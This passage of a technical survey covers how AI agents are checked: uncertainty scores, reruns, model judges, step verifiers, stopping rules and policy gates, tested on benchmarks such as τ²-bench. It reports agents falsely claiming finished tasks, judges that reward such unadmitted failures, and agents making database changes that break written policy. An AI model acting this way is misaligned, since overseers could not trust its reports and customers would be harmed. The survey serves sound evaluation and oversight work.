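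Julka's remedy is to score three things separately. The answer state is how much the sampled answers differ. The evidence state is whether the passages entail or contradict the answer, measured with the formula above. The retrieval state is whether the search found a usable path from the question's entities to the answer's. An answer entity at the expected number of links gets full credit, each link above or below that number multiplies the credit by 0.4, and an unreachable entity gets none. The retrieval risk is one minus the average credit. In the Osireion case, the sampled answers agreed, and the retrieval risk was only 0.44 because Ramesses II is nearby in the graph. But the evidence risk was 1.0 because the passages contradicted the answer.

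Disagreement among answers was the most consistent sign of errors across the question sets. Retrieval risk reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the clinical questions that Julka had used to tune it, but only about 0.5 (chance level) on two versions of HotpotQA and 0.38 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Evidence risk was no better than chance on the clinical questions, because in 74% of cases no passage entailed or contradicted the answer. The answer and evidence scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), which is some reason to combine them.

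Julka's rule accepts an answer only if its disagreement is in the lower half for its question set, its evidence risk is no higher than 0.5, and its retrieval risk exists and is no higher than 0.5. With graph retrieval, it accepted 86 of 1,117 answers (7.7% coverage). Of those, 91.9% were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers. By the cost rule above, that accuracy would be enough to issue a $20 refund automatically but far too low for a $1,000 one.

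The comparison with 69.7% overstates the rule's benefit, because 48 of the 86 accepted answers came from the clinical set, where about 95% of all answers were correct. Picking the same number from each set at random would have given about 81% precision, so the rule adds about 11 points, not 22. The gain was larger outside the clinical set, where 31 of 38 accepted answers (82%) were correct against an expected 64%, although 38 is a small sample. Accepting the same number of answers by disagreement alone gave 81.4% precision.

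The evidence and retrieval checks flagged 134 of the 141 unanimous errors with graph retrieval, but they also flag many correct answers. The full rule rejected 90% of the correct answers, although the disagreement check can reject only about half of all answers. Some errors also pass every check. In a question about the Baltic Cup, a football tournament, the samples agreed on a wrong answer, the graph connected it to the question, and the passages supported it.

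Errors that follow an empty search are easier to catch, because a developer can check whether the search returned anything. When Julka disabled the fallbacks in a stress test, the share of errors that were unanimous rose to 84%. On the clinical questions, disagreement then had an AUROC of 0.233, which means that wrong answers tended to show less disagreement than right ones. In 158 of the stress test's 178 unanimous errors, the search had returned nothing and the model answered from memory. With the fallbacks on, every unanimous error with a recorded search route followed a search that did return something, so this check would have missed those errors.

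### Changing the search to test the answer

Standard uncertainty measures can move in the wrong direction when a document is added to the context. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out axioms for how such measures should respond and tests common measures against them. One axiom requires uncertainty to rise when a document changes the answer for the worse. In the tests of this axiom, semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning, and predictive entropy, which uses token probabilities, both fell in all nine settings. This suggests that a document can make a model more confident even while misleading it, which fits experiments in which search tools raise confidence in wrong answers.

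If agreement means little when the search stays the same, one response is to change the search. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, do this for systems that alternate between reasoning and searching, which makes them closer to agents than a single search and answer. Their method, R²C, first runs the system normally and records its answer. It then reruns the task several times, each time intervening at one step:

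- **Query paraphrasing** rewrites the search query but keeps the reasoning behind it. The refund agent might search for "which payment methods can receive refunds" instead of "credit card refunds".
- **Critical rethinking** instructs the model to treat the earlier results as unhelpful or misleading and to search again.
- **Answer validation** has the model check its final answer against what the question requires.

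The first two interventions occur at a randomly chosen step, and the third occurs at the end. After each intervention, the system continues normally to a new answer. The confidence estimate is the share of reruns that reach the original answer, so it is 0.8 if four of five do.

Across five systems and several question-answering benchmarks, R²C reached an average AUROC of 0.82, more than 5% better than earlier methods. It retrieved an average of 25 different documents per estimate, compared with 16 for the other methods, and matched their performance with about three reruns instead of ten. These results support the idea that agreement is more informative when the evidence is varied. But R²C still measures agreement. If the policy page is missing from the shop's database, paraphrasing the query won't retrieve it, and if every copy is out of date, five different searches will return the same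 mistake.

More varied passages don't always help, either. In the clinical stress test, Julka reduced the overlap between the passages retrieved for different samples from 0.67 to 0.29, but the number of unanimous errors didn't change because they all came from empty searches, which left no passages to vary. Julka suggests a more targeted test, removing the entity that dominates the search to see whether the answer changes, but hasn't validated it.

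### The share of claims that pass

Checking a claim against a database can be a firmer test of support than checking it against a passage of prose. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) checked answers from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B to questions about chemicals and materials. Their verifier extracts claims such as a molecular formula or a formation energy, compares each with a reference database, and uses the share that pass as a trust score.

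On 958 answers, the trust score had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' verbalized confidence. On 484 held-out answers, correcting the trust score with a curve fitted on other answers reduced its ECE from 0.111 to 0.060. Since 81% of the held-out answers were correct, a constant forecast of 0.81 would have a Brier score of 0.154. The trust score had a Brier score of 0.121 before correction and 0.111 after, which suggests that it also carries information about individual answers.

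Part of this advantage arises because Polat and colleagues judged correctness against the same databases that the verifier consults, so errors in those databases couldn't count against the trust score. The test still shows that an external check can be better calibrated than a model's own stated confidence, at least when a suitable reference exists.

The verifier can only test claims that the software extracts. For molecular formulas in the four models' recorded answers, it caught 92% of the errors, and 51% of its flags were right. For formation energies, it caught only 31% of the errors. In an additional test, Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, but the verifier caught almost none of these errors because the model wrote the numbers as subscript characters that the software couldn't read. When the verifier flagged an error, supplying the database value usually fixed it, and these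 corrections cut the error rate for molecular formulas from 22% to 4%.

Correcting claims didn't necessarily improve the final answer. Polat and colleagues set 52 tasks whose answers depend on a checkable fact, such as calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula. The verifier flagged 58% of the responses, but 203 of the 205 audited flags had no bearing on the answer. Accuracy was 83% without correction and 80% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When they also checked the final quantity each task asked for, accuracy rose to 90%, mostly because Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 73% to 100%.

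The share of claims that pass gives every claim the same weight. If the refund reply contains nine true but unimportant claims about the order and one false promise about the credit card, it scores 0.9. Scoring the reply by its lowest-scoring claim would catch the false promise, but it would also reject a sound reply for an error in an irrelevant claim, and nearly all the flags in the audit were on irrelevant claims. The evaluator therefore has to identify which claims the answer depends on.

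The same study indirectly supports Julka's explanation of unanimous errors. Polat and colleagues expected models to invent a formula for each rare compound and repeat it across eight samples, but the answers varied, and low agreement caught 86% of the errors. These models had no retrieved passages that could have led them to the same answer. The tasks and models differ from Julka's, so this evidence is only suggestive.

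### Supported and correct are different things

A support score measures whether an answer agrees with a source, but the source can be wrong for the question. In Polat and colleagues' first check of band gaps, an electronic property of materials, the verifier flagged 116 values as errors. In 107 of those cases, the model had given a correct experimental value. The disagreement arose because the database held values calculated by a method that tends to underestimate band gaps. A wrong answer can also be fully supported. A search for the mineral rutile returned data on a more stable form of the same compound, with a different crystal structure, and an answer copied from that record would have perfect support. The refund agent could make the same error by relying on last year's policy page.

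An answer can also be correct when no retrieved passage supports it. On Julka's clinical questions, about 95% of the answers with graph retrieval were correct, although no passage entailed most of them. Some passages may have contained the evidence in specialist language that the entailment model didn't recognise. Julka tested part of this explanation on another biomedical set by replacing the entailment model with GPT-4o-mini. The AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with dense retrieval and from 0.60 to 0.63 with graph retrieval, but the share of neutral verdicts also rose. Better language understanding therefore solves only part of the problem, and the retriever often returns passages that neither support nor contradict a correct answer.

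The scoring rule can also give high scores when there is no evidence. Bal and Puhan ran their biomedical test once with no documents, and the faithfulness score rose to 0.978, higher than with any retrieval method. They explain that the software scores an answer against the retrieved text, so without any text there is nothing to contradict. Their prompt also told the model to report insufficient evidence if the documents didn't contain an answer, and such a reply makes few claims that could fail. A separate score for how directly the reply addressed the question fell to 0.287, from at least 0.658 with retrieval. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers, which is another reason for caution, but using a different judge with the same rule would not fix the problem. Evaluators can avoid it by reporting "nothing to check" separately from "passed".

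In systems that search repeatedly, accuracy is a poor guide to whether the reasoning uses the evidence. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested search agents trained with rewards for correct final answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the reasoning after each search followed from the results. On Natural Questions, two 7-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1 gave exactly the expected answer 48.0% and 48.8% of the time, but their reasoning passed the judge's test in 68.5% and 24.1% of cases, respectively. When Zhou and colleagues added rewards for faithful reasoning during training, both faithfulness and accuracy improved.

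How much this gap matters depends on the claim. A textbook can be wrong about a chemical, but a shop's current policy defines which refunds are allowed. If the policy rules out a refund to the credit card, the agent's promise of one is wrong, even if every other sentence in the reply is supported. Here a grounding check nearly tests correctness, if it uses the current policy page, includes the order record and checks the sentence about the payment.

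## Benchmark tests of repeated sampling and model judges

Often there is no reference answer in a policy page or database to show whether an agent was right. An evaluator can still rerun the agent to see whether it does the same thing, or have a second model judge what it did. But the rerun or the judge may repeat the agent's mistake.

### Turning agreement into a score

To score agreement on a question, a developer samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how the samples are split among the groups. The simplest score is the share of samples in the largest group. If three of five samples from the refund agent propose the credit card and two propose the gift card, the score is 0.6. Entropy instead sums −p × log₂ p over all the groups, where p is each group's share. A three–two split gives 0.97 bits, a four–one split gives 0.72, and five matching answers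 give 0.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning because differently worded answers, such as "I'll refund your Visa" and "the money will go back to your card", can make the same promise. It usually relies on an entailment model, which puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. This approach works better for short answers than long ones. *UMAS* (2026) tested semantic entropy on systems of several cooperating agents, whose outputs are long and contain a lot of intermediate reasoning. With Llama 4 Scout, its average AUROC was 0.489, no better than guessing.

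An agent's final message is also a poor record of what it did. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) therefore compares several ways of measuring agreement between whole runs. It tests five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on τ²-bench and BFCL-v4, another benchmark of multi-turn tool use. Each task has one reference run and three reruns with more randomness.

One of their scores compares two runs by dividing the number of kinds of action that both used by the number that either used. If the reference run looks up the order, reads the policy and pays, and a rerun looks up the order and pays, the score is 2/3. But this score ignores the details of each call, so a payment to the credit card matches a payment to the gift card. Another score avoids that problem by having a judge model (Gemini Flash-Lite) read both runs and decide whether they reached the same outcome.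 Confidence is then the share of reruns that match the reference run.

Agreement on outcomes predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.69, against 0.60 for agreement between closing messages. The AUROC for outcome agreement ranged from 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks to 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks, where the agent succeeded 11% of the time and the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other. Both of these figures are based on only 12 or 13 runs of whichever result was rarer, success or failure.

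Bouchard and Chauhan also tested a score that ranks shorter conversations above longer ones, which takes much less computation than rerunning tasks. Across the fifteen combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, its AUROC averaged 0.66, compared with 0.68 for outcome agreement. Reruns may therefore be partly detecting that some tasks are long and hard.

Agreement between runs gave better results on other benchmarks. *GraphACM* (2026) compares the actions in different runs as graphs and reached an average AUROC of 0.81 on household, app and shopping tasks, compared with 0.73 for an earlier action-based score. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models repeatedly on 200 HotpotQA questions, for a total of 8,000 runs. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed gave 87–88% accuracy, 6 to 14 points higher than single runs, with 54–62% of questions answered.

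Asking an agent for its confidence at the end of a run can be more informative than rerunning the task many times. *Last Step Matters* ran Qwen3.5-122B and GLM-4.7 eight times per task on three deep-research benchmarks. On the two that require finding obscure facts online, the agent's final verbalized confidence ranked runs better than any of ten scores based on agreement between runs. Agreement scores did better only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where the best reached 0.78 for Qwen3.5-122B and 0.82 for GLM-4.7, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for verbalized confidence.

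### Rerunning an agent that acts

If someone reruns the refund agent five times against the live payment system, the customer may get five refunds. The reruns therefore need a copy of the shop's database and a simulated payment tool. They also need simulated customer replies when the agent asks questions that the real customer didn't answer in the original conversation. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, a second model played the customer, so their agreement scores measure the combined variation of the agent and the simulated customer.

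Resampling only the agent's next action at each point in a recorded conversation, without executing it, takes less compute than rerunning the whole task. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o-mini on 50 airline tasks and got an AUROC of 0.59 at best, compared with 0.65 for outcome agreement between full reruns. The difference could be chance with so few tasks, but some difference is expected because the resampled actions are never executed, so comparing them can't show whether the agent would later have recovered.

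Three full reruns also roughly quadruple the cost of a task, although the judge that compares them adds only about $0.002. The scores can be computed only after the runs finish, which is too late to stop the original run partway through, unless the operator holds back its irreversible actions until the reruns finish.

### Mistakes that samples and models share

Agreement between runs measures how stable an agent's behaviour is, so it is evidence of correctness only to the extent that mistakes are less stable than right answers. Bouchard and Chauhan found that the judge rated the outcomes of two runs of the same τ²-bench task as matching 95% of the time when both runs had succeeded, and 40% of the time when both had failed. *GraphACM* found some tasks that the agent never solved but approached in nearly the same way on every run. Stuck retrieval is one cause of such repeated errors.

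Using a different model for the second opinion should help if the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

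If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to 3.7%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. They also tested classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its answer. The classifiers lowered the joint error rate to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

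Pairing models from different families did little to reduce joint errors. With one kind of classifier, it cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the joint error rate only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the joint error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer gains more by choosing accurate models and measuring how often they err together than by picking a different vendor.

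Some shared errors can be detected without labelled data. For example, if both models say that the refund policy allows payment to the credit card and, when asked separately, that it forbids it, they share at least one error. But if both wrongly say that it is allowed and not forbidden, their answers are consistent, and this test can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

Judges' errors are also correlated in larger panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on judging whether one sentence entails another. A panel of k judges is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1) × φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset, φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. With the same φ, adding more judges could not raise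 this above 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and people often disagree about these sentences, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But in Kohli's simulation, shared difficulty accounts for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with finer difficulty levels.

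Even different kinds of judge make correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model specialised for such decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

### Judges with a rubric

A judge can still be useful if it examines evidence that the agent overlooked. For agents that operate a computer, the evidence is mostly screenshots, and a long run may produce hundreds of them. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, April 2026) compares three designs, including WebVoyager's evaluator and WebJudge. WebVoyager's evaluator gives GPT-4o the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge has o4-mini pick the most relevant screenshots and judge the run from them and the list of actions. It leaves out the final answer because that may be false.

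The Universal Verifier starts by writing a rubric from the task alone, because a model that has already seen the run tends to write criteria that fit what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, extracts evidence from the most relevant few for each criterion, and scores the rubric. Where the screenshots contradict the agent's claims, the screenshots take precedence. A separate pass checks for side effects the user didn't request, such as an extra item in the cart. The verifier returns one verdict on how well the agent carried out the task and another on whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that does everything right but is stopped by a login wall can pass on the first and fail on the second.

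People labelled two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. The table gives each verifier's error rates in judging whether the user got what they asked for.

| Verifier and model | Failures passed, 140 internal runs | Successes rejected, internal | Failures passed, 106 external runs | Successes rejected, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
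| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The 8% is a fairer estimate than the 1%, because Rosset and colleagues refined their verifier on the internal runs. They credit the verifier's design for the improvement, but part of it came from the newer model. On the internal runs, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut WebVoyager's false passes from 45% to 10% but also made it reject many more successes. The Universal Verifier's design then lowered both error rates. On the external runs, it lowered false passes further but rejected more successes than either older design with the same model.

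A pass from the Universal Verifier is much more reliable than one from WebVoyager's original evaluator. If 30% of runs fail, the external error rates imply that 5% of the runs that the Universal Verifier passes are failures, compared with 23% for WebVoyager's evaluator.

The human labels were not entirely stable either. After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the external annotators changed about 17% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues think this suggests that the verifier had found errors that people missed, but its reasoning may also have swayed some of the annotators.

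Better agents may be harder to judge, plausibly because their failures look more like successes. Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to re-mark runs from three web benchmarks. Of the Fara-7B runs that the Universal Verifier marked as failures, the benchmarks' own verifiers had passed 23% to 60%. For GPT-5, the range was 49% to 72%. The Universal Verifier is not a perfect reference.

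### Near misses and confident endings

A stress test can isolate this weakness by changing a successful run just enough to make it fail. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this to test a judge modelled on WebJudge. In the near-miss variants, the agent saved a file under an almost correct name or in a wrong folder that looked similar to the right one. The harmless variants changed only irrelevant details, such as the size of a window or the number of open tabs. The judge accepted 12% of the near misses and 94% of the harmless variants.

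By these figures, a pass from the judge multiplies the odds of success by nearly eight. In a separate check of 100 ordinary examples, people agreed with the judge 88% of the time. But in Rosset and colleagues' tests, the original WebJudge passed 22% and 40% of real failures. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that constructed near misses don't cover everything that misleads a judge.

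They leave out the case where an agent says it has finished when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could distinguish these false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. No AUROC exceeded 0.65 across five judge models and many prompts, including some that supplied the full task specification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 0.64, with the agent's closing message removed. Reasoning models did no better, with DeepSeek-R1 peaking at 0.57.

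Judges also rated failed runs lower when the agent admitted the failure. In all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, the AUROC for picking out the unadmitted failures was between 0.18 and 0.30. A judge that rated admitted and unadmitted failures about equally would have an AUROC near 0.5. Training or selecting agents with such biased judges would reward false claims of success.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps, the problem persisted when the judge saw only a list of API calls. Some agents had only read data in tasks that required changing it. Telling GPT-4o in a checklist that read-only calls cannot complete such tasks raised its AUROC from 0.39 to only 0.54. A few lines of code could check for a missing write call and would be a better choice here than a judge.

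*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges made similar mistakes when evaluating phone agents. They passed runs that ended on a screen resembling the right one, completed only part of the task, or ignored a condition such as "cheapest".

The same benchmark tested whether judges are too lenient towards agents built on their own model family. GPT-5-mini passed 23% of failed runs by its own family and 9% of those by other agents. The other judges also found that family's failures harder to spot, and after an adjustment for this, GPT-5-mini's excess was 2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was stricter with its own family, by about 9 points. With the simplest judging method, GPT-5-mini's excess was 11 points, though the uncertainty runs from 1 to 21. A shared model family therefore doesn't prove that a judge is biased, but it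 is a reason to measure the judge's errors.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores each step as the run proceeds, so it can flag a wrong payment before it is made, whereas a verdict on a finished run comes too late. These models are usually trained on steps labeled right or wrong. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests them by giving them the history of a run, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. For the refund agent, the two actions might be refunding the gift card and refunding the same amount to the credit card.

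Real runs also contain steps that are neither right nor wrong, such as a search that finds nothing. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs, and people labeled each step as helpful, neutral or harmful. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also counts as harmful until the agent corrects it. The annotators agreed on 89% of steps.

Fan and colleagues then prompted 20 general-purpose models to do the same task. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but got only 65.8% of runs right on a stricter test, which requires the judge to find the first error or recognise that there is none. The stricter test still somewhat overstates the judges' ability, because a judge that passes every step gets full credit for every run without errors. The models did lean towards passing steps, and tended to mark both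 neutral and harmful ones as helpful.

Tool calls seem particularly hard to judge. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Sci-PRM* that GPT-5-mini judged ordinary reasoning steps in scientific problems nearly as well as their specially trained model but did much worse on steps that called a tool. Training can help. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their labelled runs, its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55% to 75%.

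Step scores can also help to choose among several attempts. On a set of research questions from the GAIA benchmark, with eight attempts at each, the most common answer was right 49% of the time. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning to judge both the outcome and the steps raised this to 64%. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the questions, so the judge passed over a correct answer on 13% of all questions.

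### A stopping rule with a limit on false alarms

A verifier that scores every step has many chances to stop a good run by mistake. If a successful run has an independent 5% chance of an unluckily low score at each of ten steps, about 40% of successful runs will get at least one such score. E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues, turns any verifier's scores into a stopping rule that limits such false alarms over the whole run.

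The method treats successful and failed runs as two sources of score sequences. After each step t, it estimates how much more typical the scores so far are of failed runs:

M_t = probability of these scores in a failed run / probability of these scores in a successful run

A ratio of 1 means that the scores carry no information, and a ratio of 10 means that they are ten times as likely in a failed run. Nobody knows these probabilities directly, but a classifier trained on past runs can estimate the ratio through Bayes' rule:

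M_t = ((1 − g)/g) × (π/(1 − π))

Here g is the classifier's estimate of the chance of success, given all the scores so far, and π is the overall success rate. If 70% of refund runs succeed and g is 0.4 for this run, the ratio is 1.5 × 2.33, or 3.5. Sadhuka and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each step, using half of their calibration runs.

If the ratio were exact, setting the threshold would require no further data. Among successful runs, the ratio's expected value stays at 1 from step to step, so Ville's inequality implies that at most 10% of them ever reach 10. This guarantee can fail when the ratio is estimated. A refinement of this rule exceeded its limit on four of the six datasets that Sadhuka and colleagues tested.

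E-valuator instead sets the threshold with the other half of the calibration runs. For each successful run, it records the highest ratio reached at any step, because a single crossing is enough to stop a run. It then picks one of the largest of these maxima as the threshold. If there are 100 successful runs and the operator wants to be 95% sure of stopping no more than 10% of future successes, the threshold is the fifth-highest maximum. This is stricter than using the tenth or eleventh, to allow for the chance that the calibration runs were unusually easy. With fewer than 29 successful runs, no maximum provides this assurance, so the method never stops a run. A limit of 1% requires at least 299 successful runs.

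The guarantee applies to successful runs that come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so it can fail if the shop changes the model, the policy or the mix of requests. It limits false alarms but not missed failures, so it holds even for a useless verifier. A rule that never stops a run, for example, has no false alarms. The limit applies to the average over all successful runs, so if a tenth of them involve damaged goods, the rule could stop every one of those and still meet a 10% limit.

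Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of factual, medical and general questions. The agents were two tool-using systems and Claude Sonnet 4, and the verifiers were Claude Haiku 3.5 and a process reward model. The verifiers' AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.70. E-valuator stayed within its false alarm limit on all six datasets and caught at least as many failures as any other method that did. The table shows the results on HotpotQA with a lenient false alarm limit of 40%.

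| Stopping rule | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Refined Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, with E-valuator's way of setting the threshold | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator made good use of a weak verifier, but its decision to stop a run is only modest evidence of failure, because it multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.5. If only 5% of runs failed, about one stop in nine would be right. The savings from stopping early were also small in some cases. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method saved 16% of the tokens but lost 14% of the correct answers. Stopping early would be more useful for the refund agent, where preventing one payment can matter more than saving tokens, but none of the six datasets includes an action that is hard to undo.

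## Benchmark tests of policy checkers

Reruns and judges estimate whether an agent was right. When a written rule governs an action, a checker can instead test the action against the rule before the agent takes it.

### Failures that raise no error

τ-bench and τ²-bench give an agent a written policy, tools that read and change a company's database, and a simulated customer. In τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, customers want to book, change or cancel flights. In its 114 retail tasks, they want to cancel, change, return or exchange orders. The benchmark marks a run mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. In 24 of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse.

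The airline policy appears only in the agent's prompt, and the tools don't enforce it. The cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists, but it will cancel a ticket that is non-cancellable under the policy and report success. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (July 2026) found that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures on these tasks were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong and no tool raised an error. Some of these may not be policy violations, because booking the wrong flight also leaves the database wrong without raising an error.

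Retail tools do more of their own checking. If an agent tries to cancel an order that has already shipped, the tool returns an error and changes nothing, so the agent can try something else. But a tool that receives only the call cannot enforce rules about the conversation, such as the rule that the customer must explicitly agree before the agent changes anything. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) checked every call that could change the database in recorded runs of Gemma-4-26B, a small open-weight model. In the airline tasks, 66.3% of these calls broke a written rule, compared with 30.8% in the retail tasks, and the rule broken most often was the one requiring the customer's agreement.

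### One refund rule, three checkers

Suppose the refund agent is about to send $990 to the credit card, and the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. At least three kinds of checker could test the call.

**A hand-written gate** is a short program that runs before the payment tool. It looks up the order and the customer's file, lists the permitted destinations, and rejects the call if the card isn't among them. The agent receives the reason and can try again. The gate uses no language model and always gives the same answer for the same call and database, but a programmer has to write one for each rule.

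Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for the airline rules, covering cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers, and changes to records the agent hasn't read. With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds found almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a test that was run only once. In 43 of its 250 runs with the gates, GPT-5.2 still attempted at least one change that they rejected.

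A gate can also mostly block correct calls. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. None of the 161 calls that the cancellation gate blocked were in the reference solution, but 40 of the 42 that the baggage gate blocked were, so the agent should have made them.

Gates help most when a customer lies. In one airline task, the customer gives a false account to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates passed this task in all 16 runs, while agents without them passed at most once in 16, because the gate takes the facts from the database instead of from the customer.

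**Compiled rules** work like hand-written gates, except that a language model derives them from the policy text. In NOMOS, the model turns each clause into a rule such as "block this tool when this condition holds", choosing from conditions that a person has already programmed. It does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that appear in most of the attempts.

Many of the extracted rules don't work. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. NOMOS finds such defects by comparing each rule with the tools' published inputs. Without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. Replaying the rules on old transcripts catches another kind of error. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, a clause telling the agent to check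 that a bill is overdue before requesting payment had become a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills.

With the repaired rules, the share of database-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. Yu and colleagues measured this with a set of hand-written rules separate from the gate's own.

But the compiled retail rules omitted two clauses, one on where a refund may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Of the 40 violating retail calls that the gate let through, 21 broke one of these clauses. The hand-written rules used for scoring had originally omitted both clauses too, and adding them raised the measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%. Without the refund clause, this gate would pass the $990 payment on to the payment tool, and the shop would depend on the tool's own checks.

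In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) have a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, write the checking code directly. One example is the rule that a refund for a cancelled order must go to the order's payment source. The code takes the order number, payment source and refund destination, and tests whether the last two match. The tool call supplies the destination, and a second model finds the payment source in the record of the run. If the source isn't there, the check returns "unknown", which doesn't count as a violation, so this check alone wouldn't stop an agent that had never looked up the order. The check would also be too strict for the returned tablet, since the shop allows refunds for returned items to go to any gift card on file.

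With checks derived from the policy and from past runs, Qwen3-30B's success rate on the retail tasks rose from 34.2% to 44.7%. On telecom tasks without a simulated customer, checks from the policy alone raised it from 32.2% to 42.1%. Adding rules drawn from past runs raised it to 71.1%, then 87.7% with a further check that the agent had made all the expected tool calls. The later gains partly reflect how the benchmark is scored. For example, the telecom policy allowed a data top-up of at most 2 GB, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB, which Bhat and colleagues discovered by studying past runs.

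**A dialogue-reading verifier** is a language model that judges each proposed change. In *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), the verifier receives the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool being called. It marks each requirement as met or not, then allows the call or blocks it with a message about what to do next. For the refund, it could check that the agent has looked up the order, that the destination is allowed, and that the customer agreed after seeing the details.

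This design depends on the conversation. In a version without the checklist, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26% of runs of airline tasks that required a change. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from the input, it failed all 104 runs.

The table shows success rates without and with each checker. "Success in all four runs" is the estimated chance that an agent completes the same task in each of four attempts.

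| Checker | Agent and domain | Success in one run | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written gates, Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, airline | 29.6% → 42.0% | 9.2% → 27.2% |
| Compiled rules, Yu and colleagues | Gemma-4-26B, airline | 39.2% → 47.6% | 21.2% → 34.4% |
| Compiled rules, Yu and colleagues | Gemma-4-26B, retail | 52.4% → 50.2% | 24.6% → 22.8% |
| Compiled code, Bhat and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, retail | 34.2% → 44.7% | not reported |
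| Dialogue reader, Kang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, airline | 64.0% → 71.0% | 46% → 58% |
| Dialogue reader, Kang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, airline | 81.5% → 84.5% | 72% → 78% |
| Dialogue reader, Kang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, airline | 70.0% → 69.5% | 48% → 60% |

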